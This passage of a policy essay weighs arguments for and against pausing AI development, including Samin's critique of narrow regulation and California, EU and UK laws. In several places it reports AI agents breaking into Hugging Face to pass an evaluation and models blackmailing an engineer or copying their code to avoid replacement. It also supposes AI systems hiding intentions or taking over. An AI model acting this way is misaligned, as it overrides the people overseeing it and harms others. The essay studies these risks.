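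Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that avoiding an overhang would make anyone safe. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might soon discover algorithms that let a thousand faster successors run on the same machines. Once a large training run ends, its chips can also run many copies of the new model. So even steady progress might end in a sudden jump. They add that Sam Altman cited overhang in 2023 as a reason to move fast and then rushed to build far more hardware. This counts against Altman's sincerity, but the overhang argument could still be right.

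### Displacement

Displacement is the shift of frontier development from those who slow down to those who do not. Belrose expects it from any pause that leaves out a major country, and she thinks every realistic pause would leave one out. She predicts that the least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign labs, perhaps remotely, that illegal labs would rent computers abroad, and that governments outside the pause would put more money into AI to get ahead.

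How likely does this have to be before slowing down is a mistake? Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% without a slowdown, 15% after a successful one, and 30% if a less careful developer takes the lead. If q is the chance of displacement, slowing down raises the risk when

(1 − q) × 15% + q × 30% > 20%

which is true whenever q is above one-third. More generally, the break-even chance is the reduction in risk from a successful slowdown, divided by the difference in risk between displacement and success.

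| Risk without a slowdown | Risk after a successful slowdown | Risk if a less careful developer leads | Break-even chance of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 18% | 30% | 17% |
| 20% | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 15% | 22% | 71% |
| 90% | 80% | 95% | 67% |

A slowdown that achieves little, as in the third row, is worth attempting only if displacement is very unlikely. The last row helps explain why the most pessimistic people worry least about displacement. If careful developers will probably kill everyone, careless ones can't raise the risk much.

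The risk under a less careful leader is the hardest input to estimate. American labs' agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, which casts doubt on the assumption, common among people who fear displacement, that a Chinese lab, say, would be much more dangerous than an American one. If the difference in care is small, as in the fifth row, slowing down can be worthwhile even when displacement is more likely than not.

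### How large are the leads?

A leader that pauses is displaced only if a rival catches up, so a pause shorter than its lead is fairly safe. Leads are currently short. On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so OpenAI was about seven weeks ahead. The order also depends on the subject, since Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A company that paused alone for a quarter could easily fall behind.

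A national law would bind all the American labs at once, which makes the lead over other countries more important. Amodei estimates that this lead is at most six to twelve months over Chinese models, which fits reasonably well with other evidence. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, but this gap is an indirect measure of China's position because a developer may keep its best model private.

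If those figures are right, the United States could pause alone for a few months without losing its lead, but not for three years. Some people would like it to save the whole lead for the moment just before AI becomes dangerous. To do that, the government would have to guess both when that moment had come and how far behind the other side was. If it left a margin for error on both guesses, it might have very little lead left to use.

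Heninger gives a reason to think that if the leader slowed down, followers would take longer to overtake it than their present lag suggests. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes one of these clusters, it usually doesn't move abroad. Other countries find it far easier to copy a technology than to advance it. Strict American rules on nuclear power seem to have held back reactor research everywhere, and countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. Russia and China approved Covid-19 vaccines sooner than Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective.

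In AI too, a pause by the leaders might slow everyone if followers rely on the leaders' published ideas or train their models on the outputs of better ones. But China is already much closer to the frontier in AI than most countries ever were in reactor design, and its government would have a strong motive to fund the remaining work itself.

### Lost research feedback

Belrose considers feedback central to alignment research. Researchers train a system, see how it misbehaves, correct it and try again. During a pause, they would have to do this on old models. She treats the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as an accidental pause. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they wrote theory and ran toy experiments, which she thinks did little good and may have misled the field.

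Belrose also doubts that anyone can stop capability research while alignment research continues, because the same advances often serve both. Her main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. The method made language models both better behaved and far more useful. If regulators had to approve safety research in case it improved capabilities, she expects that they would slow it substantially. If they exempted it, labs would have a strong incentive to describe capability research as safety research.

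The years before 2020 are a poor guide to a pause today, though, because researchers would still have every existing model to study, and before 2020 they had no capable language models. In 2023, Belrose wrote that it was hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned, but today's agents misbehave badly enough to give researchers several years of work.

*AI pause the case for ASAP* lists several reasons for a later pause and rejects them as questionable. One is to wait for better models. Another is that the public may tolerate only a limited number of months of pausing, so campaigners should save them. A third is that people would turn against AI safety if a pause came before the danger was obvious.

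There is a deeper disagreement about what researchers can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones. Belrose expects progress to be gradual unless a pause disrupts it, so that each model is only modestly more powerful than the last and researchers can use well-tested models to help align the next one. On this view, losing the 20 months of intermediate models in the overhang example is serious. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to make an AI care robustly about what its designers want, and that growing more AIs as early as possible does nothing to solve this problem. Researchers may also learn little from weaker models about the first one strong enough to overpower people.

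Belrose is optimistic partly because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. However, being able to read the numbers is far from understanding them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts those numbers during training, strengthens whatever improves the model's score. She argues that a secret plan to kill people wouldn't improve the score, so training would almost surely weaken it. But if the plan grew out of abilities that do improve the score, such as long-term planning, training would strengthen those abilities. It wouldn't correct the plan as long as the model behaved well in every situation the developers scored.

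### Pauses that never end

Barnett worries more about long pauses than short ones. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end. Legislators might ban it outright, as many countries have banned human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary pause, or set safety standards too strict for anyone to meet.

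He sorts earlier moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. The first group includes the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and the 2014 pause on experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The second includes bans on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes.

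Several of these cases are less clear-cut than his two groups suggest. Strict guidelines replaced the DNA moratorium, and Heninger notes that the rules have stayed tighter than they were before it. The 2014 pause applied to US government funding and lasted about three years. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and within two months had exploded the most powerful bomb in history. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, so countries continued to develop their weapons. A moratorium can therefore fail, later be made permanent by treaty, and still not stop the technology.

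Barnett also cites Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident turned into a phase-out of every reactor. This supports his point that a temporary measure can give its backers time to make it permanent. But Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had only recently extended its reactors' lives, so the moratorium mostly revived an old policy. American nuclear power is a better precedent for AI because it remained legal while regulators raised the requirements until new plants were hardly worth building.

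AI might be especially prone to this because its worst danger is hard to rule out. If a model could hide its intentions even under close examination, no developer could prove it safe, and Barnett doubts that researchers would meet that standard within decades. Fear of an overhang could also prolong a pause, because the longer it lasted, the bigger the jump in capabilities people would expect when it ended, and the more reluctant a cautious government would be to end it.

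A reply to one objection to a pause can strengthen another objection. Heninger doubts overhangs mainly because governments rarely lift bans completely, which is also why Barnett fears a permanent ban. Opponents of a pause can't fully press both objections either, because a pause that never ends can't end in a dangerous jump. A pause can carry some risk of each outcome, but the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

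Even a fifty-year pause would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never built AI and lost most of its potential as a result, or if something else destroyed civilization during the wait. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom AI Impacts quotes, put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI humanity had at least a 50% chance of death or steep decline within a century. Heninger finds this far too pessimistic. For comparison, he cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which put existential risk at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in a million from asteroids. If Alexander is right, a long ban could be more dangerous than building AI, but Ord's estimates imply that a century without AI would be much safer than accepting a 20% risk from it.

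### Enforcement and tyranny

A pause also becomes harder to enforce as the forbidden technology gets cheaper. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today, and chips keep improving by 49% a year and software by 3× a year. The same capability would cost about $11 million after three years and $125,000 after six. Inspectors could begin by watching a few dozen data centres, but they would eventually have to watch every university and medium-sized business, and worry about machines in private homes too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

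If the pause also stopped software progress, the same model would still cost about $90 million after six years, and far fewer people could afford to train it. But governments would have to stop research that anyone can do with a modest computer and share in an online paper. Barnett thinks this would take an unprecedented system of global monitoring, and police who suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. He points out that countries can't even agree to abolish tax havens, and a country that defied an AI pause could gain far more than a tax haven does. He therefore thinks a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a worldwide police state.

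Such a state could itself be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever overthrow it. Barnett also fears that the distrust and corruption it bred would outlast the pause, noting that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification. Creating the state might also involve violence. Belrose warns that countries inside a pause might go to war with those outside it, and quotes Yudkowsky's view that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Barnett recalls that after 1945 Bertrand Russell, a famous pacifist, wanted to threaten Moscow with nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. Russell thought nuclear annihilation was otherwise inevitable, but later changed his mind.

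Heninger answers that societies have held back many technologies for about fifty years with ordinary laws and taboos. Besides nuclear power, he lists geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), genetic modification of humans, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI might be easier to control in one respect, because only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at some stages of the chip supply chain. If investors and researchers left the field during a long pause, algorithms would also improve much more slowly than they do today, so the costs in the example above would fall more slowly.

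Unlike reactors, AI models can be downloaded. Few governments ever believed that genetically modified children would decide a war, but they may believe that AI would. Biological weapons are closer to AI in military importance, and the record there is worse, because the Soviet Union kept developing them after signing the treaty that banned them. Heninger acknowledges this, and also concedes that his evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years and has little bearing on one lasting a thousand.

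Many supporters of a pause think it would collapse long before it produced a police state. If voters and governments had to choose between universal surveillance and allowing AI research, they would probably allow the research. This makes tyranny less likely, but the pause might then fail at the worst time, when training had become cheap and thousands of groups could start at once.

The acceptable risk of tyranny depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a worldwide ban reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 10%. If lasting tyranny is as bad as an AI catastrophe, the ban would do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of lasting tyranny by more than ten percentage points. Barnett admits that he would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. In 2023 he opposed accepting a greater risk of tyranny to prevent a catastrophe, because the arguments for catastrophe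 seemed abstract and GPT-4 behaved well. The July attack by OpenAI's agents is the kind of evidence from real systems that he found missing then, although breaking into a company to pass an evaluation is still much less extreme than trying to take over the world.

### National, international and conditional pauses

The main objection to a pause in one country is that AI development would move to other countries. There is less worry that the pause would become permanent or lead to tyranny, because it would need no world government and foreign competition would limit how long voters put up with it. But competition could also force the government to end the pause abruptly. Belrose expects pressure to build as other countries catch up, until there is no time to lift the restrictions gradually. The domestic labs would then use their backlog of chips and algorithms all at once, in the middle of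 a race.

A verified international pause would largely prevent displacement, except by countries that managed to cheat, but it is the most exposed to the other objections. With no foreign rival advancing the frontier, nobody would gain experience with stronger models, and the whole world could jump ahead at once when the pause ended. The pause could also last the longest, because no outside competitor would force it to end, and it would require the most intrusive inspections. Chip controls would make those inspections tolerable for a while, but probably not forever if algorithms kept improving.

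A conditional pause preserves more research feedback because it starts only after developers have built a model that raises serious concern. A short one also creates little overhang. But the leading developer reaches the danger threshold first and has to stop while its rivals catch up. This is a serious problem mainly if some rivals are in countries that never agreed to the rule, because they could continue past the threshold. The condition for resuming also has to be achievable. A regulator that demanded proof that a model is aligned might unintentionally impose an indefinite ban. If it instead accepted strong evidence of containment, work could resume within months, but safety would then depend on the containment holding against each more capable model.

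## Can campaigning for AI regulation backfire if it leaves out existential risk?

A conditional pause guards only against the dangers its drafters had in mind, and lawmakers often learn about those dangers from the people who lobby them. Some campaigners who fear extinction talk to lawmakers about bioweapons, fraud or jobs instead, because these sound less strange. They hope that any regulation will slow AI a little and leave them something to build on. Mikhail Samin (2023) argues in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* that the resulting laws can make an existential catastrophe harder to prevent.

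### Samin's argument

Samin shares the fear of extinction and wants regulation that addresses it. His main argument has four premises:

1. Lawmakers write rules against the harms they have heard about. If campaigners mention only bioweapons and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), the rules will target bioweapons and jailbreaks.
2. Developers can solve those problems and continue training more capable models.
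3. Lawmakers then think they have dealt with AI and turn to other matters.
4. Persuading them to reopen the law is harder than persuading them to write the right one at the start, partly because campaigners now have to reveal a worry they had kept to themselves.

He concludes that such a campaign may only mean that "we all simply die a bit later". The first two premises show that a narrow law would do little about existential risk, but the claim that it does harm depends on the other two.

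Samin supports the first premise by guessing that politicians who tried to prevent technological progress have usually lost, or their countries have. He thinks governments therefore prefer to manage a technology's side effects and let it develop, unless someone gives them a reason that never applied to earlier civilian inventions, such as extinction rather than job loss.

He illustrates the argument with a hypothetical government that requires AI models to resist jailbreaks and bans them from helping anyone make a bioweapon. OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks in GPT-6, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. AI development seems to slow down, but both companies keep training larger models while obeying the law. Eventually an AI system meant to help people supervise other AIs starts pursuing its own goals, and everyone dies.

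The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly fits this story. A law on jailbreaks would not have covered it, because nobody had jailbroken OpenAI's agents.

But the story probably understates what narrow rules can do. A company that has to prove its models resist jailbreaks needs testers, security staff and records that an inspector can read, all of which a later rule on loss of control would also require. If jailbreaks turned out to be impossible to fix, the law might block every new model, but Samin thinks it would be foolish to risk the future on that happening.

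Samin's fourth premise describes the obstacles facing a campaigner who comes back after the law has passed. They have to get lawmakers' attention again, convince them of a different and much larger danger, and explain why they never mentioned it before. They also have to win over everyone who accepted the first deal. Samin imagines legislators who agreed to delay the economic benefits of AI slightly while developers fixed jailbreaks. Once the jailbreaks are fixed, the same campaigners announce that the country still can't have the benefits, for an unrelated reason. The labs would be unlikely to take the campaigners' side.

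How much damage a narrow law does depends on how likely an adequate law was without it. Suppose an adequate law would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and that it has a 10% chance of passing if no narrow law passes first. The overall risk is then 19%. If a narrow law halves the chance of an adequate one, the overall risk rises to 19.5%, so the narrow law has to lower the risk by at least half a percentage point in some other way to be worth passing. But if the adequate law had at most a 1% chance, losing that chance entirely would raise the risk by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. Samin's argument therefore matters most to people who, like him, think lawmakers would act on existential risk if someone explained it to them properly.

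Samin also rejects settling for a law that merely delays the catastrophe, because he thinks many such laws would lower the chance of survival. (He has two further worries, that talk of dangerous AI may tempt governments to race for it and that campaigners may make technical mistakes outside their field.)

### His revisions and his critics

After talking to people who work on policy, Samin softened part of his position. In a comment under the post, he wrote that it might be fine to use other risks to get access to policymakers, and then talk about existential risk as well. This allows a campaigner to start with bioweapons as long as they also bring up existential risk, and lawmakers who hear about both dangers early won't feel deceived later.

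He also became more worried about unprepared outreach, whether or not it mentions existential risk. Campaigners who contact policymakers without consulting experienced policy staff and specialist lawyers can ruin other groups' efforts. People in Washington told him that some of the failures he had feared had already happened. He now thinks campaigners often do better when they bring a draft bill rather than a general concern, and when they come with an introduction and an experienced colleague. Because policymakers are polite to nearly everyone, he judges their interest by how much work they do after a meeting, not by how friendly they were in it.

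Samin later added that he had changed his mind further and the post and comment no longer fully represent his views, though he thinks they still communicate something useful. The original argument is still worth examining because many opponents of near-term framing rely on some version of it.

Several readers of the post defended imperfect rules. One wanted to shift the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose without seeming extreme. On this view, even a flawed law would establish that AI is an unsafe industry that needs oversight, and it might make alignment and interpretability research more attractive to companies than simply increasing capability. If a warning shot (a visible AI incident short of catastrophe) then occurred, governments would already have rules to build on.

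Samin doubts that governments would learn the right lesson from a warning shot alone. He thinks they see AIs as "powerful guns that can kill but also spill out money". After an accident, he expects they would guard AIs more closely against criminals and terrorists, but wouldn't consider that AIs might act on their own unless someone had already explained this.

Another reader thought campaigners could push hard for modest policies, such as safety tests before release, and mention existential risk as far as politics allowed. Meanwhile, they would gain the knowledge and contacts they need to ask for more. A third described regulation as a series of experiments, in which lawmakers learn from simple rules how to write complicated ones. That reader also doubted that a law aimed only at extinction could pass while voters were worried about deepfakes, since politicians have to face the next election.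 Most policy develops through this kind of gradual learning, but it depends on having time for several rounds and on no single mistake being fatal.

### A calculation and its break-even point

One of the readers put numbers on the disagreement. They depend on take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The reader gives 80% to a slow take-off and 20% to a fast one. Strategy A has a 50% chance of working if take-off is slow and no chance if it is fast. Strategy B has a 5% chance in either case. In the context of the debate, A stands for winning achievable rules now, and B for seeking drastic action from the start. The chances of survival are

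A: 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 0% = 40%

B: 5%

To find the break-even point, let p be the probability of a slow take-off. The two strategies are equally good when

p × 50% = 5%

which gives p = 10%. Even someone who is 85% sure of a fast take-off should choose A. So the belief about take-off, which the reader seems to treat as decisive, barely affects the answer. The result comes from the assumption that A is ten times as likely as B to work when take-off is slow.

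| Chance that A works in a slow take-off | Chance that B works in either case | Break-even probability of a slow take-off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 100% |

The break-even probability is B's chance divided by A's. The reader offers the 50% and the 5% as examples, without evidence for either, and Samin would reject the 50%. He argues that an AI as good at hacking as the best humans, but much faster, could break into almost every computer and kill everyone without first improving itself. In that case, weak rules would not be enough even if take-off were slow. The reader replies that an AI would still need people to maintain its power supply and hardware. Unless it could quickly invent replacements for them, it would have to behave well while people built the robots it needed, which might give them time to react.

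The calculation also treats A and B as independent alternatives, but Samin argues that pursuing A can spoil B. This hardly matters here, because the reader gave B only a 5% chance of success to begin with, but it could matter a great deal if that estimate were higher.

### California's frontier AI laws

If lock-in is common, we would expect legislators to be content with a narrow law and attempts to extend it to catastrophic risk to fail. If gradual expansion is common, we would expect legislators to add duties until the law covers the worst dangers. Three sets of laws offer some evidence about which is more common.

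In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, openly presenting it as a bill to prevent catastrophic harm. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, accept liability for some harms and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

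Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He feared the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

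Some of the best evidence for lock-in is that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophe, while citing his laws on nearer harms as examples of a better approach. This doesn't prove that those laws led to the veto, since he gave other reasons, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes it to the tech industry's objections.

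Newsom then asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and Wiener based a much narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. The bill requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but doesn't set a standard for them to meet. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below extinction, but the listed causes include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

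Wiener's own statement for SB 53 stressed that California could lead on both innovation and safety, and did not mention extinction. The committee's analysis did, citing the one-sentence statement of 2023. It also described experiments in which models tried to blackmail an engineer or copy their own code to avoid replacement, and added that experts disagree considerably about the risk. Legislators who read the analysis therefore knew that some of the bill's supporters feared far more than 50 deaths.

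Industry lobbying weakened the bill, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Legislators dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public. A company could obey the law that Newsom signed in September 2025 and still train any model it liked, as Samin's second premise predicts.

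The lawmakers did not regard the matter as settled, however, and in September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires the state to have a register of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both, while a software trade association warned of fragmented regulation. The legislators behind the bills spoke of safety in general terms. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that companies shouldn't grade their own homework.

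Laws about near-term harms did not crowd these out either. In the same session, California restricted automated decisions about firing workers and required independent child-safety audits for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom ordered officials to convene experts on stronger rules. He issued the order after the Hugging Face attack and asked for changes that would make companies report similar incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so that definition was poorly suited to an attack on computers.

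The experts' recommendations of November 2026 would restore much of what California had rejected or cut, and in places go further:

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required every year | None | Required throughout training, development and deployment |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down their models | None | Developers must demonstrate that they can, and the state can order it |
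| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 48 hours for critical incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Some employees | Extended to contractors and former employees |
| Use of AI to build AI | No limit | No limit | The state could set limits |

The reasons have also become more explicit. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which closely follows the governor's announcement, warns that without checks people could lose sight of AI development and lose control of it. None of these recommendations is law yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsom's term ends in January, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether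 to sign any that pass.

California is good evidence that a weak law need not stay weak. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits might return under the next governor, and they were back on the agenda within months. But California is a poor test of Samin's argument, because catastrophic risk was a stated purpose of both SB 1047 and SB 53. Gradualism also doesn't fully explain what happened, because Newsom's order and the November announcement both cite recent accidents, and California might have responded the same way without SB 53. The law did give officials a reporting system and a set of definitions to amend, which is much quicker than starting from nothing.

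It also requires the state's technology department to recommend every year, starting in 2027, whether to change which models and companies the law covers. Samin wanted campaigners to secure a way to change a law before settling for a narrow one. The annual review is a modest version of this, since the department can only make recommendations.

The federal government could still lock in a weak standard. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI, and Wiener has suggested that SB 53 would make a good national standard. If Congress adopted it and barred states from going further, no state could require much more than transparency. SB 53 already prevents Californian cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models. So far, though, other states have copied the law and built on it. New York enacted a frontier safety law in December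 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law requiring the annual independent audits that California had dropped.

### The EU AI Act and the UK Online Safety Act

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 to protect safety and fundamental rights and to give companies one set of rules across the single market. The proposal regulated AI by use, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the law was still being negotiated, and legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties for these models, but the final Act kept them.

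The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers have to test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's preamble mentions problems of control and of alignment with human intent. A code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four risks to assess.

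So a law that began with ordinary harms came to cover the danger Samin cares about most, but legislators made this change before they passed it. His fourth premise is about reopening a finished law, and the Act's later history fits that premise better. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The new bans concerned harms that people already recognised. Advocates of gradual change tend to overlook the risk that a government that reopens a law can also weaken it.

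The delay did not affect the frontier rules, however. The duties for general-purpose models, which are the provisions closest to existential risk, had applied since August 2025, while the ones for hiring and policing are delayed. Framing a rule around near-term harms therefore doesn't guarantee that it will survive lobbying.

Britain's Online Safety Act has widened repeatedly since it passed. Public pressure for it grew after the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017, spoke out about the harmful posts Instagram had shown her. Ministers promised to make the country the safest place in the world to be online, and the Act became law in October 2023. Ministers can add priority offences, and the regulator, Ofcom, can extend its codes without fresh legislation. In 2026 the government moved to cover AI chatbots more fully, after people used xAI's Grok to create intimate images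 of others. It also introduced a power to restrict children's access to whole categories of service. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but Parliament debated repeal and rejected it.

These additions protect people from harmful content and services. None of them requires a developer to keep control of a frontier model, and a separate AI bill has stalled. The Online Safety Act shouldn't be blamed for the lack of such a requirement, because the government founded an institute to test frontier models within days of the Act becoming law. The Act doesn't appear to have made catastrophic risk easier or harder to address.

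Lawmakers in these places didn't pass a law and then stop paying attention, which would have been the strong form of lock-in. But they mostly extended their laws to cover harms that had just become visible. Britain and the EU responded to fake intimate images, and California responded to runaway agents. If this pattern holds, lawmakers will extend a law about near-term harms to cover loss of control only after an accident makes that danger obvious, and perhaps only if someone has already explained what the accident means. Three cases can't settle the question, especially since nobody can observe whether stronger laws would have passed if these had not.

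### Honesty about motives

Advocates who hide their fear of extinction could win better laws and still wrong the legislators who voted for them, so whether concealment works is a separate question from whether it is honest. Samin objects to concealment on both grounds, but he spends only a few words on the dishonesty and most of the post on the consequences.

Leaving something out isn't always deceptive. A campaigner who worries mainly about extinction might also support incident reporting because it would help catch fraud, and say so to a legislator. Legislators don't expect a complete list of motives. The omission becomes deceptive when the campaigner lets the legislator believe that fraud is the only concern, or denies worrying about extinction when asked.

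Fraud might justify a duty to report incidents, but it would hardly justify a power to halt frontier training. A legislator who hears only about fraud can't judge whether such a power is worth its drawbacks, or tell which parts of a bill to protect. For example, a legislator who thinks a bill is about fraud against customers may agree to exempt models that a company uses only internally, although a dangerous loss of control could begin with one of those models.

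One of Samin's readers finds the worry about dishonesty unrealistic, because people in politics constantly say things out of loyalty to their side rather than belief. That may be true, but a common practice can still be deceptive. The objection also implies that hiding motives wouldn't damage trust, which is doubtful because AI campaigners often ask lawmakers to rely on their expertise, and many have published their fears where any journalist can find them. Samin suggests judging a plan bad if it would stop working once the officials whom campaigners had befriended read a newspaper article about the campaigners' real motives.

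A campaign can use several arguments without anyone hiding their reasons. Unions, civil society groups, AI safety organisations and Anthropic all supported SB 53, and the committee's analysis described deepfakes, bioweapons and loss of control together. Samin accepts that campaigners can honestly argue for slowing down without mentioning existential risk if they are extremely careful. A campaigner who expects extinction can therefore argue for regulation because of job losses if they believe that argument, but they should be ready to answer honestly when a legislator asks what worries them most.

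## Can warning about existential risk backfire?

An honest warning about existential risk can still do harm. A government that learns AI could overpower humanity may decide to build it first. If campaigners make predictions that fail, or claims that an expert can easily refute, people may stop trusting them. Companies and governments may also use the warning to justify rules they want for other reasons. Better wording can prevent these harms only where they come from mentioning the risk carelessly, rather than from mentioning it at all.

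### Warnings that encourage a race

The second of Samin's three worries is that officials who hear that a technology is dangerous may want it for themselves. He expects intelligence agencies to hear points about what AI can do "ten times louder" than points about the danger. For example, a campaigner might ask for controls on computing power so that criminals can't get models that hack everything. An official who believes such models are coming might decide their own country needs one first. Samin thinks the campaigner's argument could be acceptable, but only if campaigners make it extremely carefully.

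One well-documented case of warnings backfiring comes from terrorism. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that they had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. A superintelligence that nobody could control would be much less useful to an army than weapons that their owner can aim at someone else. So warning explicitly about loss of control should tempt governments less than warning about near-term hacking or bioweapons, provided they take in the whole message.

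However, some people understood the whole warning and built AI anyway. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later, he emailed Elon Musk, who had also been warning about AI in public. Altman thought stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, and in December they and several others announced OpenAI. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start the company, though Altman was partly teasing.

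The warnings probably helped create OpenAI, but it's hard to tell how much they sped up AI. Google had bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, so strong language models would probably have come eventually. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off a commercial race. By then, some of OpenAI's staff had left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which became another competitor.

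The original Manhattan Project has a similar history. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start American work on the bomb, and Germany never came close to building one. Szilard and Altman both understood the danger well. They feared that someone worse would build the technology first, and describing the danger explicitly does not remove that fear.

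A government can reason the same way. Suppose it values winning a race to superintelligence at +10, losing at −10, a catastrophe at −100, and a world where nobody builds superintelligence at 0. Suppose also that it would win if it raced, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever builds the system:

Racing: 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 100 = −12

Stopping while the rival continues: 0.80 × (−10) − 0.20 × 100 = −28

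If the rival will continue regardless, the government does better by racing at any risk below 100%, because a catastrophe harms it equally whoever causes it. A more frightening warning therefore doesn't change its decision. But if the rival might stop too, the size of the risk matters a great deal.

| Chance of catastrophe | Racing | Stopping while the rival continues | Stopping is better if the chance that the rival also stops is |
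|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | −14.5 | Never high enough |
| 20% | −12 | −28 | Above 57% |
| 50% | −45 | −55 | Above 18% |

A government that believes the risk is 50% would stop racing with much less trust in its rival than one that believes it is 20%. One that puts the risk at 5% would race even if it were certain the rival would stop. So a warning can make an agreement easier to reach, but a government that sees no prospect of an agreement may respond to the same warning by racing.

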